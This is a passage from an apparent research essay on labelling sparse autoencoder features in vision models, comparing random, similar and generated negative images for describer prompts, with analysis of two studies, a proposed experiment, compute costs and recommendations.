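This explanation is sensible, but some of the best labels for faces describe global properties. With generated negatives, "Nighttime outdoor lighting" scored 95% and "Warm yellow/orange colour cast" scored 89%. These hand-picked successes may not be typical, but they suggest that success depends on whether the generator can change the property without changing the rest of the picture. It can change the lighting on a face and keep the face, but a satellite image of open water may contain little besides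 the water.

Generator quality, as Meissen and colleagues measured it, doesn't explain why generated negatives did better on faces than on satellite images. They generated pictures from unsteered vectors, ran them back through the model and compared the new vectors with the originals. The match was worse for faces, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for satellite images.

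The generator's errors are large compared with the change that steering makes. An image has 20 active features on average in these SAEs. If they contribute equally and at right angles, removing one leaves a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{19/20} = 0.97$ with the original. The generator's errors may do little harm if both pictures in a pair share them, but if each picture has different errors, the pair contains many false differences that the describer could report.

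### Why the two studies disagree

Bouanani and colleagues got better labels with similar negatives than with none. They didn't test random negatives, so the two studies conflict only over whether similar negatives are better than none.

Even there, the disagreement is only with the GPT-4.1 results. For Qwen3-VL, similar negatives added about six points compared with no negatives. Qwen3-VL and some of the InternVL describers are small. Perhaps a weak describer gains from almost any comparison, while a strong one does well without negatives and is mainly hurt by bad ones. But the describer's strength can't be the whole explanation, because the largest InternVL3 model gained the most from similar negatives, and they also improved the labels that GPT-5.2 wrote for skin images.

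The remaining explanations are inferences, since nobody has tested them directly.

The most likely explanation is that many of the similar images in the Meissen study still contained the concept. CSP rejects any image whose activation is above the unit's mean, but the steering-based search has no such limit. Steering does little to keep these images out, as a short calculation shows.

Let $v$ have length 1, and let $r$ be the part of the positive's vector at right angles to $v$. Steering the activation to zero leaves only $r$. A candidate image with a vector of length 1 can be written as $bv + q$, where $b$ is how much of the concept it contains and $q$ is everything else. Its similarity to the steered vector is

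$$\cos(bv + q,\; r) = \sqrt{1 - b^2}\;\cos(q, r).$$

If the concept is one of 20 equal parts as before, then $b^2 = 1/20$ and $\sqrt{1 - b^2} \approx 0.97$. An image that still contains the concept therefore loses less than 3% of its similarity. If it matches the rest of the positive at 0.90, it scores 0.88 and ranks above an image without the concept that matches at 0.87. A target above zero, just under the threshold, would make the penalty even smaller.

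If most of the negatives are like this, the contrastive prompt rules out the right label.

The exact target seems to matter less than the missing ceiling. The selection rule set the target at the 90th percentile of inactive activations for faces with GPT-4.1, the 75th for satellite images and the 70th for tissue. Faces had the target closest to the threshold, yet they lost the least when similar negatives were chosen by image vector. Those negatives scored 2.3 points below using no negatives for faces, 4.4 below for tissue and 5.5 below for satellite images.

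The size of the SAE may also matter. The face and satellite SAEs have only 512 features, 20 of which are active at a time, so the average feature is active on 3.9% of images, compared with 0.2% for the 30,000-feature SAE in the first CSP experiment. The features in a small SAE have to be broad, and images that resemble a positive are more likely to share a broad concept than a narrow one.

Meissen and colleagues could use their existing labels to check whether breadth is the problem. Their Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features so that the first group must reconstruct the vector alone, which pushes broad concepts into the early groups. The 512 features are split into groups of 32, 64, 128 and 288. If breadth is the problem, similar negatives should do worst in the first group.

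All three datasets are also narrow. Two random faces share most of their content, so a random negative in a face dataset works partly like a contrastive one. This could explain why random negatives did so well, but not why similar ones did worse than using no negatives. The skin images in the CSP study are just as narrow, yet similar negatives helped there.

Meissen and colleagues say that similar negatives did badly because real images that differ only in the concept are rare. Such images probably are rare, but similar negatives did especially badly on the satellite test set, which has 137,367 images, more than twice as many as the ImageNet validation set.

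The similarity measure seems to matter less. The two kinds of similar negative in the Meissen study use different measures, yet their scores differ by at most 1.1 points. Both measures come from the model under study, so CLIP could have produced better matches. But for the skin images, Bouanani and colleagues also measured similarity with the model under study, and their negatives helped.

Finally, the scoring may hide the benefit of similar negatives. Suppose a feature responds only to komondors, and the test has 100 komondors and 100 random images, 12 of which show other dogs. The label "dog" has a precision of 100/112, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. If the judge recognises only 85 of the komondors, "komondor" scores lower, with an F1 of 0.92. If the 100 inactive images all showed other dogs, "dog" would fall to 0.67 and "komondor" would stay at 0.92. But SCS has a similar weakness because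 it also uses ordinary images, so the scoring can't easily explain why the two studies disagree.

### An experiment to settle it

The easiest check, which needs no new labels, is to count how many of Meissen and colleagues' similar negatives activate the feature. If a large share do, the missing ceiling is probably the cause, but if hardly any do, that explanation is wrong.

A fuller experiment would compare no negatives, random negatives and similar negatives, using the same describer, prompt and number of images for all three. It would then repeat the comparison, changing one setting at a time.

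| Possible reason | What to change | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| Similar negatives still contain the concept | Add CSP's activation ceiling to the steered search | Similar negatives do better than none |
| The features are too broad | Train a small and a large SAE on the same model | Similar negatives help only with the large SAE |
| Random images from a narrow dataset are already similar | Use everyday photographs instead of faces | Random negatives lose their lead |
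| The similarity measure is poor | Search with CLIP instead of the model under study | Similar negatives do better |
| The test images are too easy | Score the same labels on similar inactive images | Labels from similar negatives move ahead |

The last row is a good place to start after the count, because it needs only new test images that the describer has not received.

Images with known differences would make the results easier to interpret. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) mentions SUB, a dataset of bird images with controlled substitutions of single concepts. SUB is designed for models that predict named concepts, not for SAEs, but if a feature responds to one of the substituted concepts, the right label is known in advance, so the experiment wouldn't have to rely on SLQ or SCS alone.

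### What each type of negative costs

Random negatives cost almost nothing to find, because the activations are already available from the search for positives. Similar negatives require more arithmetic. For an SAE with 49,152 features, 30 positives per feature and 50,000 probe images, a direct search takes

$$49{,}152 \times 30 \times 50{,}000 \approx 74 \text{ billion}$$

dot products. This is less daunting than it sounds. With embeddings of 512 numbers, a modern GPU can do it in under a minute once the embeddings are stored.

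CSP can avoid most of this work because its positives are probe images. Comparing every image with every other takes only 2.5 billion dot products, and the results fit in about 5 GB at two bytes each. For any positive, the program can then look up the nearest image under that unit's ceiling. The steered search can't use this shortcut because each steered vector is new.

Any kind of negative makes the prompt longer. GPT-4.1 uses one token for each patch of 32 × 32 pixels, so a grid of 24 images of 256 × 256 pixels takes 1,536 tokens. Adding a second grid of that size, filled with negatives, for each of 49,152 features would take another 75 million tokens. Testing each label on 200 separate 256 × 256 images takes 12,800 tokens, about four times as many as both grids together.

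Generated negatives take by far the most compute if no suitable generator exists. Meissen and colleagues trained ConceptDecoder for about 3.5 days on four A100 GPUs, or 14 GPU-days, for a dataset such as the faces or the satellite images. A generator trained on one model's vectors can't directly accept another's, so studying a new model generally requires more training. They avoided this training for the tissue images by using PixCell-256, a public generator that already accepted vectors from the model under study, but generated negatives did worst on that dataset.

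A translator between the two models can reduce the training needed. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) keep an existing generator fixed and train a small network to turn concept activations into the generator's input. Changing one activation then changes the picture, for example by making a bird's head more yellow. They learn the concepts and the translator together, so the method doesn't directly apply to units in a model that is already trained. This could work for SAE features, but it would still need an existing generator for the right kind of image.

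Choosing the settings is extra work that is easy to overlook. Similar negatives need an activation ceiling and perhaps a minimum similarity. To choose among candidate labels, CSP also subtracts some of the content shared with the negatives from the positives' embeddings, and a setting called $\gamma$ controls how much. The best value was 1.0 for ResNet-50 units but 0.5 for skin images when the candidate labels came from contrastive prompts. Trying another value takes little computation, but every new label has to be scored, and DMA scoring requires generating new pictures. The images used to choose $\gamma$ should also be separate from those used for the final test, or the reported score will be too high. Bouanani and colleagues suggest this kind of calibration as future work.

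### Editing the positives instead

General image editors could make negatives much easier to generate, because nobody has to train them for a particular dataset. They edit a picture according to an instruction such as "replace the carton with a cushion". Meissen and colleagues suggest trying large generative models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX, and several recent papers use editors in related ways.

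Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image editor to test finished labels by removing the labelled concept from images and measuring how far the unit's activation falls. For the carton unit, a large fall after removing the carton would support the label "carton", while a small fall after removing the cat would count against "cat". If any edit lowers the activation, the editor's artefacts may be responsible, so each edit also serves as a check on the other.

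Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, start with a concept and look for features that respond to it. An object detector lists what is in a road scene, and a vision-language model uses the list to write realistic edits, such as adding pedestrians only where there is a crosswalk. They then apply the edits with an image editor and record which SAE features of a driving model respond. Some features responded to the state of a traffic light or to a stop sign.

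Editing is especially useful for this model because its features also depend on the car's recent motion and planned route. The image accounted for 14.3% of the features' variation directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. Two similar photographs from different drives could therefore activate a feature differently because the motion or route differed. An edited pair keeps both the same.

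Both papers use edited images to test a unit's response, not to help a describer propose a label. Interpretability agents such as MAIA come closer to using edits as negatives. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, MAIA gives a multimodal language model tools to generate and edit images, so the model can try an edit and revise its hypothesis. A simpler pipeline could edit each positive once per candidate label, then use the versions that barely activate the unit as negatives in a second prompt.

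An editor needs a candidate label, but ConceptDecoder does not. If all the candidates are wrong, no edit will remove the real concept. The editing instruction also has to protect the rest of the image. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), which edits pictures to check a model's explanations of its answers, calls for instructions that state both what must change and what must not. Replacing an object can be better than deleting it. One edit in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) replaces the 1950s cars on a street with cars from the late 1990s, leaving an ordinary street scene with no empty spaces.

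Some filtering is possible before the images reach the describer. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, describes three checks that developers use when they collect training examples for editors:

- CLIP similarity between the new image and the instruction, to see whether the edit happened
- CLIP similarity between the two images, to see whether the overall content survived
- the average difference between their pixels, to catch changes elsewhere in the picture

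For neuron labelling, the unit's own activation is an important fourth check. If an edit passes the other three but the activation stays high, the edit has removed something the activation doesn't depend on.

Image editors don't solve the problem of global concepts. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) includes a church without its steeple and a Dalmatian without its spots, which are both easy to imagine, but it also includes a beer glass image with "bubbly", "glass" and "beer" removed. An editor has to fill the space with something, and the describer may pick that out as the difference between the images.

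### Which type to use

For a narrow dataset with no suitable generator, random negatives are the safest choice. They are easy to obtain, they rarely contain the concept unless the unit is active on many images, and they gave the best results on tissue and satellite images. They also suit global concepts, for which a matched negative is hard to define.

Similar real images make most sense as negatives when the image collection is large and varied and the unit responds to something narrow. Random photographs give the describer little information about such a unit, and a collection of this kind is more likely to include good matches. An activation ceiling is essential, and it is worth checking some of the selected images for concepts that the ceiling failed to exclude. This recommendation relies on the CSP results and the reasoning behind them, because no experiment has shown that similar negatives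 beat random ones on everyday photographs.

Generated negatives are worth trying for local concepts when a good generator or editor already exists, especially if the collection has few similar images. The results for faces don't justify training a new generator just for this purpose.

A mixture of random and similar negatives might be more reliable than either alone, though neither team tested one. In the carton example, suppose the describer receives the nine positives along with four random images and five images of cats without cartons. The earlier score is then 8/9 − 5/9 = 0.33 for "cat" and 1.0 for "carton". If the search mistakenly returns five cats in half-hidden cartons instead, "carton" still scores 1 − 5/9 = 0.44, ahead of "cat" at 0.33. With nine such images and no random ones, "carton" would score 0.
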